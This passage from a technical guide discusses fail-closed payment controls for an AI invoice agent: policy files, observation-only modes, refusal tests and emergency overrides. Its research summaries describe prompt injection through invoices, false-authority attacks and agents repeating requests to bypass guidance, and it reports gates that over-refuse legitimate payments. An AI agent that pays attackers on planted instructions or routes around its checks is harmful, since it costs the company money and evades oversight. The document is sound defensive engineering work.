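If any of the five stops being true, the agent becomes inactive again. The system should check all five after every change and before every payment. If it only records the agent as "active" on launch day, the status will still be "active" after two of the three finance managers have left. While the agent is inactive, held payments stay on hold, even if they were approved earlier.

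An inactive agent can't pay even a $40 bill that needs no approval. A company that finds this too strict could let payments under $1,000 continue, but then nobody may notice that the managers are missing until the next large invoice. During a short vault outage, however, the link still exists, so the system refuses the affected payments and leaves the agent active.

### A configuration for the invoice agent

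This sample puts the company's rules in one file. The format is illustrative and does not belong to any product.

```
agent: invoice-agent
mode: enforce
default: deny
on_error: deny
currency: USD
funding_vault: supplier-payments-account
credential_vault: bank-signing-service
payees: approved-suppliers
pay_alone_up_to: 1000
pay_with_approval_up_to: 10000
monthly_cap_per_supplier: 20000
approvers: finance-managers
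quorum: 2
requester_may_approve: no
hold_expires_after: 2 working days
on_expiry: deny
```

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `agent` | Ties the rules to one verified identity, so another agent cannot use them |
| `mode` | Makes the enforcement point act on decisions instead of only recording them |
| `default` | Refuses any payment that no rule permits |
| `on_error` | Refuses a payment if the engine cannot evaluate a rule, for example because the ledger is down |
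| `currency` | Gives the limits a unit and refuses payments in any other currency |
| `funding_vault` | Names the only account the agent may pay from, which rules out a fallback card |
| `credential_vault` | Names the service that signs payments, so the agent never holds the bank password |
| `payees` | Limits payments to suppliers on the allowlist |
| `pay_alone_up_to` | Lets the agent pay up to $1,000 without asking |
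| `pay_with_approval_up_to` | Holds payments between $1,000 and $10,000, and refuses larger ones |
| `monthly_cap_per_supplier` | Refuses a payment that would take a supplier above $20,000 for the month |
| `approvers` | Names the group that decides on held payments |
| `quorum` | Requires two people from that group to agree |
| `requester_may_approve` | Stops whoever requested the payment from counting toward the quorum |
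| `hold_expires_after` | Gives the approvers two working days |
| `on_expiry` | Refuses the payment if they do not answer in time |

Some products already write out the default. A sample in PolicyLayer's *AWS just made the case for deterministic policy at the MCP gateway* includes the line `"default": "deny"` next to a rule that limits refunds to $1,000. A reviewer can see this line and notice if someone changes it.

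If a line is missing, the program should reject the whole file instead of guessing a value. It should also check that the values make sense together. If someone entered 10000 for `pay_alone_up_to` and 1000 for `pay_with_approval_up_to`, no payment would reach the finance managers.

The documentation for Kova, an open-source toolkit for agent wallets, includes a sample policy with a similar mistake. The policy limits each payment to 5 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain) and requires human approval above 10 SOL. Kova applies the spending limit first, so it refuses every payment large enough to need approval. This mistake is secure, but it means the approvers never receive a request.

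### How Kova and Agent Assembly treat an empty policy

Kova's engine will not start if its list of rules is empty. According to Kova's *Security Model*, an engine with no rules would allow every transaction. The engine allows a payment if every rule allows it, and that condition is trivially true when there are no rules.

If a rule throws an error, Kova denies the payment. It also denies a payment that needs approval if the developer has not connected a way to contact approvers. If Kova fails three times in a row to write to its audit log, it blocks all payments.

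However, Kova accepts any list with at least one rule. A wallet whose only rule is "five transactions a minute" will start, and the agent can then send any amount to anyone, up to five times a minute. Kova's guide to its engine calls a rate limit plus a spending limit a common minimal setup, but Kova's *Production Deployment* calls the allowlist the most important line of defense and warns developers not to skip it. The activation condition "policy non-empty" should therefore require a payee allowlist, a limit on amounts and an approval rule.

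A restart can also weaken a complete policy. Kova can keep its spending totals in memory or in a database. If it keeps them in memory, every restart resets them to zero, and an agent that has used up its daily limit can spend it again.

Agent Assembly, another open-source project, checks an agent's actions at a gateway. It combines policies for the whole installation, the organization, the team and the agent, and applies the strictest result. If it finds no policy at any level, it denies the action and gives the reason as "no policy — fail-closed", according to AI Agent Assembly's *Protection and enforcement*. An administrator who reads this in the log knows that the whole policy is missing, not just a rule for one supplier.

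AI Agent Assembly's fail-closed behavior also has gaps. As in Cedar, a prohibition does not apply if it refers to a value that the engine cannot find. AI Agent Assembly describes this as deliberate. Its engine allows any action in which it finds no violation, so a policy document that exists but sets no limits would apparently allow everything.

Both are small projects, and these descriptions come from their own documentation. One won't start without rules, while the other starts but denies requests. The second design is useful for payments because the engine can still record what the agent tried to do.

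### Observation-only mode

A new policy usually contains mistakes, and observation-only mode lets the company find them in the log before the policy blocks real invoices. If the log shows 30 invoices the policy would have refused in the first week, and 28 came from honest suppliers missing from the allowlist, somebody can correct the list before it delays any payments.

Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which became generally available in March 2026, offers an observation-only mode called LOG_ONLY. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts the agent's tool calls and checks each one with a policy engine. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two separate switches for this mode, one for the whole engine and one for each policy. The opposite setting has a different name on each switch.

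| | Policy set to ACTIVE | Policy set to LOG_ONLY |
|---|---|---|
| **Engine set to ENFORCE** | The policy affects the decision, and the gateway enforces it | AWS logs what the policy would have done |
| **Engine set to LOG_ONLY** | AWS logs the decision, and the gateway blocks nothing | AWS logs what the policy would have done, and the gateway blocks nothing |

An administrator can easily misread these settings. In AWS's sample list of policies, one policy has the status ACTIVE but the enforcement mode LOG_ONLY, which means it only observes. Someone who looks only at the status would think the policy is in force. Even a policy whose enforcement mode is ACTIVE blocks nothing if the engine is in LOG_ONLY.

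AWS's documentation is inconsistent about the engine's default mode. The guide gives it as ENFORCE, while AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* lists the mode as a required field. Either way, leaving the field blank does not select LOG_ONLY, the observation-only mode. But AWS recommends starting in LOG_ONLY, so many teams will choose it and then have to remember to switch to ENFORCE.

If they forget, the agent remains ungoverned, but the log still fills with refusals, so everything looks normal. If a single permission is left in LOG_ONLY, the engine refuses payments it should allow, and a supplier soon complains. A prohibition left in LOG_ONLY may go unnoticed, because the engine allows payments it should refuse.

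AWS counts how often a LOG_ONLY policy would have changed a decision, and treats a steady zero as a sign that switching the policy on will not block current traffic. That count can mislead when a company tests two new policies together. Suppose one lets the agent pay travel agencies and the other caps those payments at $500. AWS compares each new policy only with the active ones. No active policy permits the payments, so the engine already refuses them all. The cap therefore changes no decisions, and its count stays at zero even if someone mistyped the limit as $50,000.

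Observation-only mode can also hide setup faults. The gateway needs three permissions to use the policy engine, but the AgentCore command-line tool omits them when it creates the gateway's role. According to AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions*, one missing permission causes failures in LOG_ONLY that stay hidden until someone switches to enforcement. Without the permissions, the gateway then denies every call, which is secure but could stop all invoice payments on launch day.

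The security company Trend Micro warns in *Configure Policy Engine for AgentCore Gateway* that agents can call any tool on a gateway that has no policy engine. It tells administrators to check the gateway's policy engine setting and treat "null" as a failure. A gateway in LOG_ONLY mode would pass this test, so administrators should also check the mode.

Setting a deadline for the end of report-only mode keeps a company from forgetting to enforce its controls. Microsoft adds some sign-in policies to customers' accounts in a report-only state. If an administrator leaves them there, Microsoft turns them on after at least 90 days and sends a notice 28 days beforehand. Ninety days is too long to leave controls unenforced on an agent that can already pay suppliers. The company could instead let the agent only propose payments during the trial, while employees make the real ones. This produces the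 same log without putting money at risk.

### When a language model writes the policy

AgentCore can convert a plain-English policy into Cedar, so a finance manager could write the invoice rules without learning Cedar. The conversion may lose part of what she meant, though.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, both at Apple, tested this kind of conversion by having Anthropic's model Claude translate 372 access rules from an existing collection, written in ordinary English, into Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. As a baseline, they used a single prompt to request valid code that denies access by default and keeps the original meaning. Their own method first extracts who may do what to which resource and under what conditions. It then checks these details against a list of permitted terms, generates the code, and compiles and tests it. If separate checks find that a condition was lost, the code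 goes back to the model for correction.

The method produced a correct policy for 50.3% of the rules, compared with 15.3% for the single-prompt baseline. Most of that gap comes from rules the baseline never translated, since it returned code for only 77 of the 372. On those 77, the method got 90.9% right and the baseline 74.0%. "Correct" means the code compiled and passed a style check and two kinds of automatic test. It doesn't guarantee that the policy matches the author's intention.

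The errors that matter most for payments came from small groups within the 77:

| What the English rule contained | Single prompt | Step-by-step method |
|---|---|---|
| A prohibition | Wrong in 5 of 8 (62.5%) | Wrong in 1 of 8 |
| An ownership condition, such as "their own records" | Missing in 3 of 5 (60%) | Missing in none |
| A status condition, such as "pending" | Missing in 4 of 9 (44%) | Missing in none |

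With so few cases, the percentages are rough. They still show that the faults occur, and a compiler does not detect them.

In a typical faulty prohibition, the model set the default to deny but wrote no deny rule. Such a policy still refuses everything, including the action its author wanted to prohibit, so Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy overstate the danger when they write that it "enforces nothing". The default was correct in all 77 baseline policies.

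Under the default-deny formula, omitting a prohibition changes the result only for requests that some permission matches and no other prohibition blocks. Suppose the finance manager writes "the agent may not pay suspended suppliers" and the model omits the deny rule. If the company has no other rules, the agent still can't pay suspended suppliers. But if another rule lets it pay everyone on the allowlist, it can also pay any suspended supplier on that list.

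Real payment policies always contain permissions, because otherwise the agent could not pay anyone, so a missing blocking rule is worth testing for. The test must use a payment that a permission allows, such as one to a suspended supplier on the allowlist. A payment to someone not on the allowlist would fail with or without the blocking rule, so it would not show whether the rule is missing.

Missing conditions are worse because they widen a permission, and default deny doesn't block a request that matches a permission. If "the agent may pay pending invoices" loses the word "pending", the agent may also pay invoices that the company has already paid or canceled.

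The study did not test AWS's converter, payment rules or Cedar. Its method also generates tests from its own interpretation of the English sentence, so if that interpretation is wrong, an incorrect rule can still pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate test generation from that interpretation. Until then, someone who knows what the rule should do should write the test payments by hand.

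### Breaking each control on purpose

A refusal test removes one control and checks that the payment stops for the expected reason. The company should run these tests in the Linked state, when the agent has only a few dollars. The activation condition does not apply to test payments yet, because it would refuse them all and the company would not learn whether the engine behind it refuses them too.

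| What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing and requests a $1 payment to the company's own account | The payment goes through |
| Deletes the policy | Refusal with the reason "no policy", and a message to the policy's owner |
| Unlinks the funding vault | Refusal with the reason "no funding vault", and no charge to any other account or card |
| Empties the approver group and requests a payment that needs approval | Immediate refusal with the reason "not enough approvers", not a hold |
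| Stops the policy engine | Refusal when the enforcement point's time limit passes, and an alert to an engineer |
| Disconnects the ledger | Refusal with the reason "monthly total unavailable" |
| Switches the engine to observation-only mode and requests a forbidden $1 payment | Refusal, because the enforcement point does not accept this mode for payments |

For the approval test, the tester can temporarily lower the $1,000 threshold to 50 cents, so that a failure costs only a dollar. Before the next test, the tester should restore the control and repeat the ordinary $1 payment to confirm that it goes through. Without this check, an agent with the wrong bank password would pass every refusal test, because none of its payments would work.

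Tests should also check the reason for each refusal. Kova has a circuit breaker that blocks every transaction for a while after a set number of consecutive denials, five by default. If a tester runs six refusal tests in a row, the circuit breaker refuses the sixth payment, so the sixth test seems to pass even if the control it was meant to check is broken. A successful payment between tests resets the count. The tester should read the reasons in the operators' log, because Kova removes details from the messages it sends to agents.

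Some products can check a payment without sending it. PolicyLayer's *SDK Overview* describes a "dry run" that shows a developer whether the policy would allow a transaction. Developers can test many rules quickly this way, but a dry run does not show whether the enforcement point applies the policy engine's decisions, so the company still needs some tests with real money.

"Delete the policy" can mean more than one thing. On AgentCore, deleting every Cedar policy makes the engine deny everything, while removing the engine from the gateway lets agents call any tool. The company should test both. A vendor's tests are a useful start but may not cover missing controls. Kova's launch checklist includes testing every rule with a payment it should allow and one it should deny, and submitting the same payment twice, but not deleting the rules.

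### Do customers keep the defaults they get?

Refusal tests protect only the companies that run them. Other companies depend on the settings the vendor chose, so it matters whether they keep them.

The best figures come from Microsoft's sign-in service for workplace accounts. The company spent years promoting multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) there. In 2017, 0.7% of monthly users had it, and the share was 1.8% a year after Microsoft made it free for all customers in 2018. In 2019 Microsoft began turning on "security defaults", which include multifactor authentication, for new customer organizations. According to Microsoft, more than 80% of them left the defaults on. From 2022 it extended the defaults to existing customers, and more than 94% of those kept them.

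Microsoft also reports 80% fewer compromised accounts among organizations with the defaults. All these figures are internal, and the comparison is observational, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The 94% comes largely from small customers with simple setups who had never changed their security settings and were unlikely to change a new one. Microsoft noted early on that only a few hundred organizations had opted out, mostly to use a product with finer controls, so turning the defaults off does not always weaken security.

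For agents, this evidence supports building in a limit instead of advising customers to set one. It is weaker evidence that customers will accept a default that refuses payments. Multifactor authentication delays an employee by only a few seconds. But an agent that refuses every payment does nothing useful until someone changes its settings, so every customer will change them, and a hurried one may permit everything. A default that allows limited spending, such as Circle's monthly cap, is closer to what Microsoft tested.

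Customers may keep a permissive default just as long. SecureAuth's product for controlling agents denies every request when there are no rules, but each new organization starts with an "Allow all" rule so that agents "work out of the box", according to SecureAuth's *Access Policies*. SecureAuth's *Create a policy* advises customers to edit or delete this rule once their own rules cover what their agents need. If customers treat the rule as Microsoft's customers treated security defaults, many will never change it, and their agents will keep access to every tool.

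### Changing the rules later

After launch, the company will edit the policy to add suppliers, raise limits and replace approvers. An edit can undo any of the defaults, so permission to edit the policy is as sensitive as permission to make payments.

The agent should not be able to edit the policies that limit it, and no employee should be able to edit them alone. AWS recommends one role for running the gateway and another for managing policies, with a further permission for policies that cover every gateway. The separation is incomplete, because the role that edits policies also needs permission to call the gateway. Someone with that role may be able to permit a payment and then request it, so a second person should review each edit. Fireblocks' *Managing policies via the API* describes two ways to change policies, publishing directly or creating a draft that people can review first. A company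 should use drafts for any change that loosens a limit.

Kova does not allow changes to a running engine's rules. To raise a limit, a developer has to create a new engine, which makes an unnoticed change less likely. The company can get a similar effect on other platforms by recording which version of the configuration passed the refusal tests. Any edit creates a new version without test results, so the agent becomes inactive under the activation condition. To avoid interrupting payments, the company can test the new version on a copy of the system and then switch to that copy.

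Updates can also remove an agent's limits by accident. In AWS's *Manage Policies and Policy Engines*, the sample command for updating a policy replaces it with one that permits anyone to do anything. The sample is only meant to show the format, but a developer who copies it and runs it with a real policy's identifier would remove that policy's limits. Trend Micro notes that an update to an AgentCore gateway replaces its entire configuration, so an administrator who changes the gateway's name and leaves the policy engine out of the update could disconnect the engine.

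Deleting all the rules returns a product to its default behavior, which may be stricter or looser than the company's rules were. On AgentCore, deleting the last policy leads to refusals, and AWS does not let anyone delete a policy engine that still contains policies or serves a gateway. Fireblocks instead restores its permissive default rules. An administrator who wants to stop an agent quickly should therefore add a prohibition instead of deleting permissions. AWS's sample code for a refund agent includes an emergency policy that forbids all refunds. The company could prepare a similar policy for payments, keep it in LOG_ONLY, and switch it to ACTIVE when needed. AWS applies the change within a few seconds, but it has no effect if the engine itself is in LOG_ONLY.

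## Is refusing always the better default?

An agent that passes every refusal test will still refuse some invoices the company wanted to pay. Whether refusing is the better default depends on how many bad payments it prevents and how many good ones it delays.

### What gates prevent and what they block

Most tests of prevention use prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an invoice. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts a gate between an agent and its tools. Each time the agent requests an action, the gate runs seven checks. If all pass, it issues a short-lived token for that action only. Otherwise, it denies the request.

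The banking policy lets the agent send money only to pay a bill or make a payment, and only after it has obtained permission to check the balance in the same session. Each token allows one transfer within 30 seconds. The recipient must also have support from a trusted source, such as the user's own request. If an account number appears only in text that the policy marks as untrusted, the gate refuses the transfer.

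Suresh and Gao tested the gate on two existing benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones, spread over banking, travel, Slack and office work. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked tasks, from which they built another 51 without attacks. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 with and without the gate. They also ran AgentDojo with Progent, a rival system in which a language model writes the policy while the agent works.

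With GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo, the gate reduced attack success from 33.2% to zero. The agent completed about as many tasks under attack as before (75.0%, compared with 75.7%), but its completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 7.2 percentage points. With GPT-4o, attack success fell from 45.6% to 5.1%, and the agent completed 78.4% of ordinary tasks, 3.1 points fewer than without the gate. Progent completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks, often failing because its policies allowed only the values that the model had anticipated.

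These results cover all four kinds of work, not just banking, and come from a single run of each setup. Suresh and Gao also wrote their policies after reading the task descriptions. A company has to write its policy before it sees future invoices, so it will probably block more legitimate payments than they did.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a system that converts a written policy into fixed rules. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, the main rule lets the agent pay only people whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history. On these tasks, attack success fell from 46.5% to zero across 288 attacked runs, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%.

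That drop comes from only 48 runs of each setup, and its margin of error includes zero. The gate refused just three payments in the ordinary runs. One was a refund that the agent was about to send to the wrong account, so the refusal was right. The other two were attempts to pay a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. The gate would also refuse the packaging supplier's first invoice, because the company has never paid that account before.

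| Test | Attack success without the gate | Attack success with the gate | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and Gao, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| Suresh and Gao, AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| Suresh and Gao, InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | −11.7 points |
| Suresh and Gao, InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | −5.9 points |
| Yu and colleagues, AgentDojo banking | 46.5% | 0% | −8.3 points |

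In a much larger test, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks that people had written for a public contest to talk a payment agent into sending money. Across 14 models, under the three policies that allowed only certain recipients, agents without a gate paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 attempts. With the gate, they did so in none of 69,297 attempts, though 25,370 of those attempts still included a permitted payment. Every request came from an attack, so the test could not measure how many honest payments the gate would block. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the gate.

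### Tests that take something away

All three tests compare a working gate with no gate. None removes the policy, the vault or the approver from a working system to see whether payments stop. Uchibeke comes closest, with a setting in which the agent has no permission to pay anyone. The engine denied all 9,385 transfers that the models requested in that setting. But it was working normally and reading an empty list of permissions, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the engine lost its policy.

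Part of the case for refusing payments when a control is missing rests on tests in which researchers deliberately broke controls in systems that don't handle money. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) compares fail-open and fail-closed systems for agents that raise alerts and update tickets, under faults such as invalid authorization and crashes. *ARACDE* (2026) describes a database that consults the Cedar policy engine, and reports that the database let no requests through when testers cut its connection to the engine.

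The harm from a missing rule is easier to measure. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), an agent received two AgentDojo tasks in a row, with no attack in either. It completed the second task in 41 of 60 sessions when the system wrote a new policy for each request, compared with only 7 when the system kept the policy from the first request. A company that writes its allowlist once and never updates it makes a similar mistake, although its suppliers change more slowly than the tasks did.

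How a system refuses also affects how much permitted work the agent completes. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, tested agents on airline customer service. A fixed guard raised the share of forbidden requests that the agent handled correctly from 86.5% to 96.9%, but cut the share of permitted changes it completed from 43.3% to 21.2%. When their own system told the agent which required step it had missed, the agent handled 97.9% of forbidden requests correctly and completed 58.7% of permitted changes. An agent can bypass this guidance by ignoring it and repeating the request, so a payment system would still need a strict gate behind the guidance.

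A system can also shorten the delay by preparing a payment that it cannot yet send. *CAGE-1* (2026) describes a $75,000 vendor payment that lacks the required approval. The system prepares the payment, marks it as having no effect, and refuses to send it. Once the payment is approved, the system runs the same request again, so nobody has to re-enter the details.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a control is missing and the company has to choose between paying the invoice and refusing it. Let p be the chance that the payment is wrong, L the money that the company could not recover if it is, and C the cost of delaying a payment that turns out to be right. Paying costs pL on average, and refusing costs (1 − p)C. Refusing is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

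p > C / (L + C)

For the packaging invoice, L is $4,800. If the delay costs $50 in staff time and late fees, the threshold is 50/4,850, or about 1%, so the company should refuse unless it is about 99% sure that the payment is right. Other payments have very different thresholds, as these invented examples show.

| Payment | L | C | Refuse if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging invoice, with no way to recover the money | $4,800 | $50 | 1% |
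| The same invoice, if the company could recover 90% | $480 | $50 | 9% |
| Insurance premium due tonight, where a lapse would cost $2,000 | $4,800 | $2,000 | 29% |
| Deposit due today that secures $10,000 of profit | $4,800 | $10,000 | 68% |
| Five-cent database search, where waiting wastes 50 cents of staff time | $0.05 | $0.50 | 91% |

A default applies to every payment that meets the same fault, so L should include everything the agent could spend before someone stops it. This makes the last row a weaker argument for letting small payments through than it seems, because an agent stuck in a loop could buy 10,000 searches for $500 before anyone noticed. If no policy exists and the vault holds $60,000, L may be the whole $60,000. Even if refusing delays ten invoices at a cost of $50 each, the threshold is then only 0.8%.

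The company also needs a good estimate of p. Its usual fraud rate is a poor guide, because attackers may know that a control is down or may have disabled it themselves. Published tests don't settle p either, because their results differ widely. Suppose hidden attacks are the only cause of wrong payments. In Yu and colleagues' banking test, 46.5% of attacks succeeded without a gate, so p would pass 1% once about one invoice in 45 carried an attack. In Uchibeke's test, only 0.18% of attempts reached a forbidden recipient without a gate, so p would stay below 1% even if every invoice carried an attack. The tests used different models and attacks, and one contestant's session produced 67 of the 140 bad transfers in Uchibeke's test.

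The rule is most useful when the two sides are far apart. A company does not need a precise estimate of p to decide that an ordinary invoice can wait until tomorrow. For the insurance premium, it would need to know whether p is closer to 10% or 40%. It probably can't find that out during an outage, so it should decide beforehand how to handle such payments.

In the banking test, the gate reduced completion of ordinary tasks by 8.3 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, at $50 for each uncompleted task, the whole gate costs roughly $4 a task. Without it, the average loss per attacked task would be $2,232 if each successful attack took $4,800. On those figures, the gate pays for itself if more than about one task in 500 contains an attack.

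### The case for refusing everything

A company that always refuses when a control is missing doesn't have to estimate p during a fault. AegisAgent's *ADR-0005* (2026), the design record of a gateway that checks agents' actions, argues that refusal has to be the default because every component will eventually encounter a case its author didn't anticipate. A working component has to decide when an exception applies, and that component may be the one that has failed.

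Refusing by default need not stop all of the agent's work. According to AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide*, the gateway can still allow low-risk, read-only actions when, for example, its audit system is full. An invoice agent could then keep comparing invoices with purchase orders and have the payments ready when the system recovered.

The harm from refusing by default grows with the number of components that can cause a refusal. AegisAgent refuses risky actions if the gateway, the database, the audit system or the approval service fails. Suppose a payment depends on five components, each of which works 99.9% of the time and fails independently. At least one will be down for a total of about three and a half hours a month. That hardly matters for the packaging invoice, but it could matter a great deal for a premium due tonight.

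A strict default also enforces rules that are wrong. Yu and colleagues' system was instructed to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but it once turned this into a rule against requesting payment for overdue bills. They replayed old conversations against the rule and found that it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. A company can estimate how many good payments its rules would stop by testing them on the invoices it paid last year.

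### The case for continuing within a small cap

Card networks have an alternative to stopping all payments when the bank that issued a card cannot answer a payment request. Through stand-in processing, the network can answer for the bank, within limits arranged in advance. Stripe Issuing, a service for creating payment cards, offers a related choice to businesses that use their own software to approve each card payment. A timeout setting determines whether the payment goes through if that software does not answer in time. A company whose agent pays with such a card should check this setting, because it can cause payments to be approved when the policy engine fails.

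The strongest argument for a cap is that it limits the loss whatever p turns out to be. If the agent can spend at most $200 while the policy engine is down, the company knows the most it can lose and can weigh that against the small bills that would otherwise go unpaid. The cap is also compatible with default deny, because someone wrote the permission in advance for a specific fault.

The database in *ARACDE* has its own permissions, and the external policy engine can only add to them. If the engine fails, users lose the added permissions but keep the database's own. A company could likewise store a short list of essential payments, such as rent and electricity, in the enforcement point and use the engine for everything else.

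A cap works only if the enforcement point can count spending without relying on the broken component, and can count correctly when several requests arrive together. In a small test in *ZeroGate* (2026), eight programs competed for a limit of three units, and the gate admitted exactly three. A payment system that checks the total first and updates it afterwards might admit all eight.

The cap should also cover a whole month rather than a single outage, because otherwise an attacker who can cause an outage every day can take $200 every day. It should apply only to suppliers the company has paid before, because a cap alone does not distinguish good payments from bad ones. In one of Suresh and Gao's scenarios, a comparison system that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before the limit stopped it.

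A cap works better as a fallback during an outage than before setup is finished. In an outage, the company has already decided whom the agent may pay, and the system has only lost access to that decision. If nobody has written a policy, the company has made no such decision, and the cap is whatever the vendor chose. A cap also works less well when an approver is missing, because payments under $1,000 never needed approval, and letting larger ones through would remove the check from the payments the company wanted checked.

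### The case for allowing and monitoring

Some companies prefer to let payments through and look for problems afterwards, and they have some good reasons. Most payments are correct, and someone reviewing a completed payment can check facts that weren't known beforehand, such as whether the goods arrived. Prior approval can also be a weak check, since people who receive many requests tend to approve them out of habit.

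The break-even rule shows when monitoring is enough. If reviewers catch a share r of wrong payments in time to recover the money, the expected unrecoverable loss falls from L to (1 − r)L. For the packaging invoice, catching 90% raises the break-even threshold from 1% to 9%. Monitoring suits a bank transfer scheduled for tomorrow if the company can still cancel it tonight. It is a poor fit for blockchain transfers, because r is close to zero once the network has confirmed them.

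*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes between denying an action before it runs and denying it afterward. Withholding the result of an action that has already run does not prevent its irreversible effects, so a product can report a payment as "denied" after the money has gone. The paper also recommends recording actions that the system never evaluated as a separate category. The company will underestimate p if it logs them as approved and overestimate p if it logs them as violations.

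Reviewers may also accept whatever they find. In a test in *Bank-World* (2026), an agent had to divide $10,105.91 between a customer's operating account and a loan, but the customer had not said how much he needed for payroll. In one attempt the agent asked, then put $6,000 in the operating account. In another it noted that the amount was missing, put all the money in the operating account and offered to change it later. Without checking with the customer, the simulated colleague told it to leave the money there. A real colleague might have checked, but leaving a completed payment alone takes less effort than questioning it, so reviewers need a reason to look closely.

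Allowing payments and monitoring them is a reasonable default where the company can reverse a payment and has measured how often it does so in time. It is a poor default when the policy is missing, because the reviewers would have no rules to check the payments against.

### If an attacker disables the policy engine

If the system refuses every payment when the policy engine is down, an attacker can stop the company's payments by taking the engine down. Flooding a server with requests may be enough, without stealing a key or deceiving a manager. The attacker can do this the day before wages are due and demand money to stop.

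AegisAgent's design record rejects the alternative of failing open and sending an alert, because an attacker who can cause an outage, or who waits for one, would get "unchecked execution exactly when they want it most". *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) applies the same reasoning to withdrawn permissions. Its broker rejects a request if it cannot reach the service that tracks revoked certificates. Otherwise, an attacker with a revoked certificate could cut the broker off from that service and keep using the certificate.

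The reply is convincing about theft, because failing open exposes whatever the agent can spend, while failing closed only delays the company. It is less convincing about an attacker who wants to disrupt the company, since refusing is what that attacker hopes for. AegisAgent accepts this drawback and concludes that keeping the gateway running matters more than it would for ordinary software.

Refusing stops the agent, but the company's staff can still make payments themselves. A finance manager can pay wages on the bank's website while the agent is down, as long as the manager still has access and the volume is manageable. A company whose agents make thousands of payments a day cannot make them all by hand, so the more it automates, the more it has to spend on backup engines.

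An attacker may be able to block an agent's legitimate payments without touching the engine, by provoking a refusal. Suresh and Gao's gate gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1 and lowers it whenever the gate denies a request. The score starts at 0.8 by default, and one denial lowers it to 0.56. Their banking policy requires at least 0.8 to send money. By those figures, one planted instruction that the gate correctly refuses would also block the agent's legitimate payments, and the score would need 79 normal actions to recover. Three denials in a row remove all of the agent's permissions. In their tests of these settings, the legitimate request in each trial still went through, but a payment company should test what happens to the next invoice after a refused attack. Blocking the document that contained the instruction may be safer than blocking the agent.

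### Actions that can continue in an emergency

The problem with refusing everything is clearer with robots than with payments, because a robot may be holding something heavy when it stops responding. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system that halts all actions when its controls fail, and acknowledges that halting may itself cause failures when time is short.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a way around this. An operator signs a description of a robot's mission, and a gate rejects every action outside it. The gate also rejects actions when a signature, a data source or the gate's own software fails. However, the operator can authorize a few emergency actions in advance, under a separate policy with narrow conditions. These include stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position, and asking a person for help.

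Most of these actions have something in common that carries over to money. They reduce what the robot is doing, and they don't let it pursue a new goal. A financial agent could have a similar list:

- **Cancel an order that it placed itself.** The condition is that the supplier has not shipped the goods and charges no cancellation fee.
- **Cancel a scheduled payment** before the bank sends it.
- **Freeze its own card,** which only a person can unfreeze.
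- **Return unspent money** to one company account, whose number an administrator has fixed in advance.
- **Alert a named person** through a channel that does not depend on the policy engine.

None of these sends money to an outsider. Paying the insurance premium early would not qualify, however urgent, because an attacker could make almost any payment look urgent. Selling an investment in a falling market would not qualify either, because the sale itself could lose money.

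Canceling an order is the most doubtful item. If an attacker persuades the agent that the packaging supplier has gone bankrupt, the agent may cancel boxes the factory needs on Monday. The company could limit the agent to one cancellation a day and require confirmation through the supplier's system, not by email.

Conditions like these are easy to leave out. During testing, Chepuri and Srivastava found that their gate had wrongly let a robot return to base. The policy was meant to allow this only when the battery was low, but nobody had encoded that condition, so the gate correctly applied an incomplete policy. In a payment system, the equivalent would be an agent that can cancel any order at any time because someone forgot to write "before shipping".

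Some emergency actions also depend on the components that may be missing. To withdraw a spending permission on a blockchain, the agent needs a signature from the credential vault and usually a small fee from the funding vault. The company should test each emergency action with each component switched off.

### When people override a refusal

An emergency override lets people send a payment that the system has refused. Without one, an employee with a deadline may give the agent a personal card or delete the rule that blocked the payment, and either workaround could remain in place long after the emergency.

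Like an ordinary approval, the override should cover one exact payment and expire soon. Chepuri and Srivastava apply the same rule to robots, so a supervisor's approval for one restricted room does not give access to the others. The agent should not be able to request an override, since it could then respond to every refusal by requesting one.

A standing emergency policy is riskier. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, lets an agent hold an everyday policy and an emergency policy with a different limit. The engine approves a payment if either policy permits it, and sends it for review if neither does. If the everyday limit is $1,000, the emergency limit is $10,000 and both policies are active, the agent's limit is $10,000 even when there is no emergency. The emergency policy should therefore stay inactive until a person turns it on, and expire after a few hours. The protocol requires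 human authorization for any change that broadens an agent's permissions.

The company can also decide in advance which faults allow an override. DFNS does something similar, with separate switches for different kinds of screening failure. If the policy engine is down, two managers can compare the invoice with the purchase order themselves. If the bank account on the invoice has just changed, they should not override until someone has called the supplier on a known number.

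Fraudsters who cannot get past the gate will target the override. In Uchibeke's contest, the most common attack was a false claim of authority, accounting for 1,609 of the 4,371 attempts. A tired manager may believe such a claim, even though it has no effect on a gate that checks only the recipient and the amount.

If someone overrides the agent and pays an invoice by hand, somebody has to mark it as paid before the agent restarts, or the agent may pay it again.

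### Payments that pass every check

A default takes effect only when a control is missing or broken, so it makes no difference when every control works and the payment is still bad.

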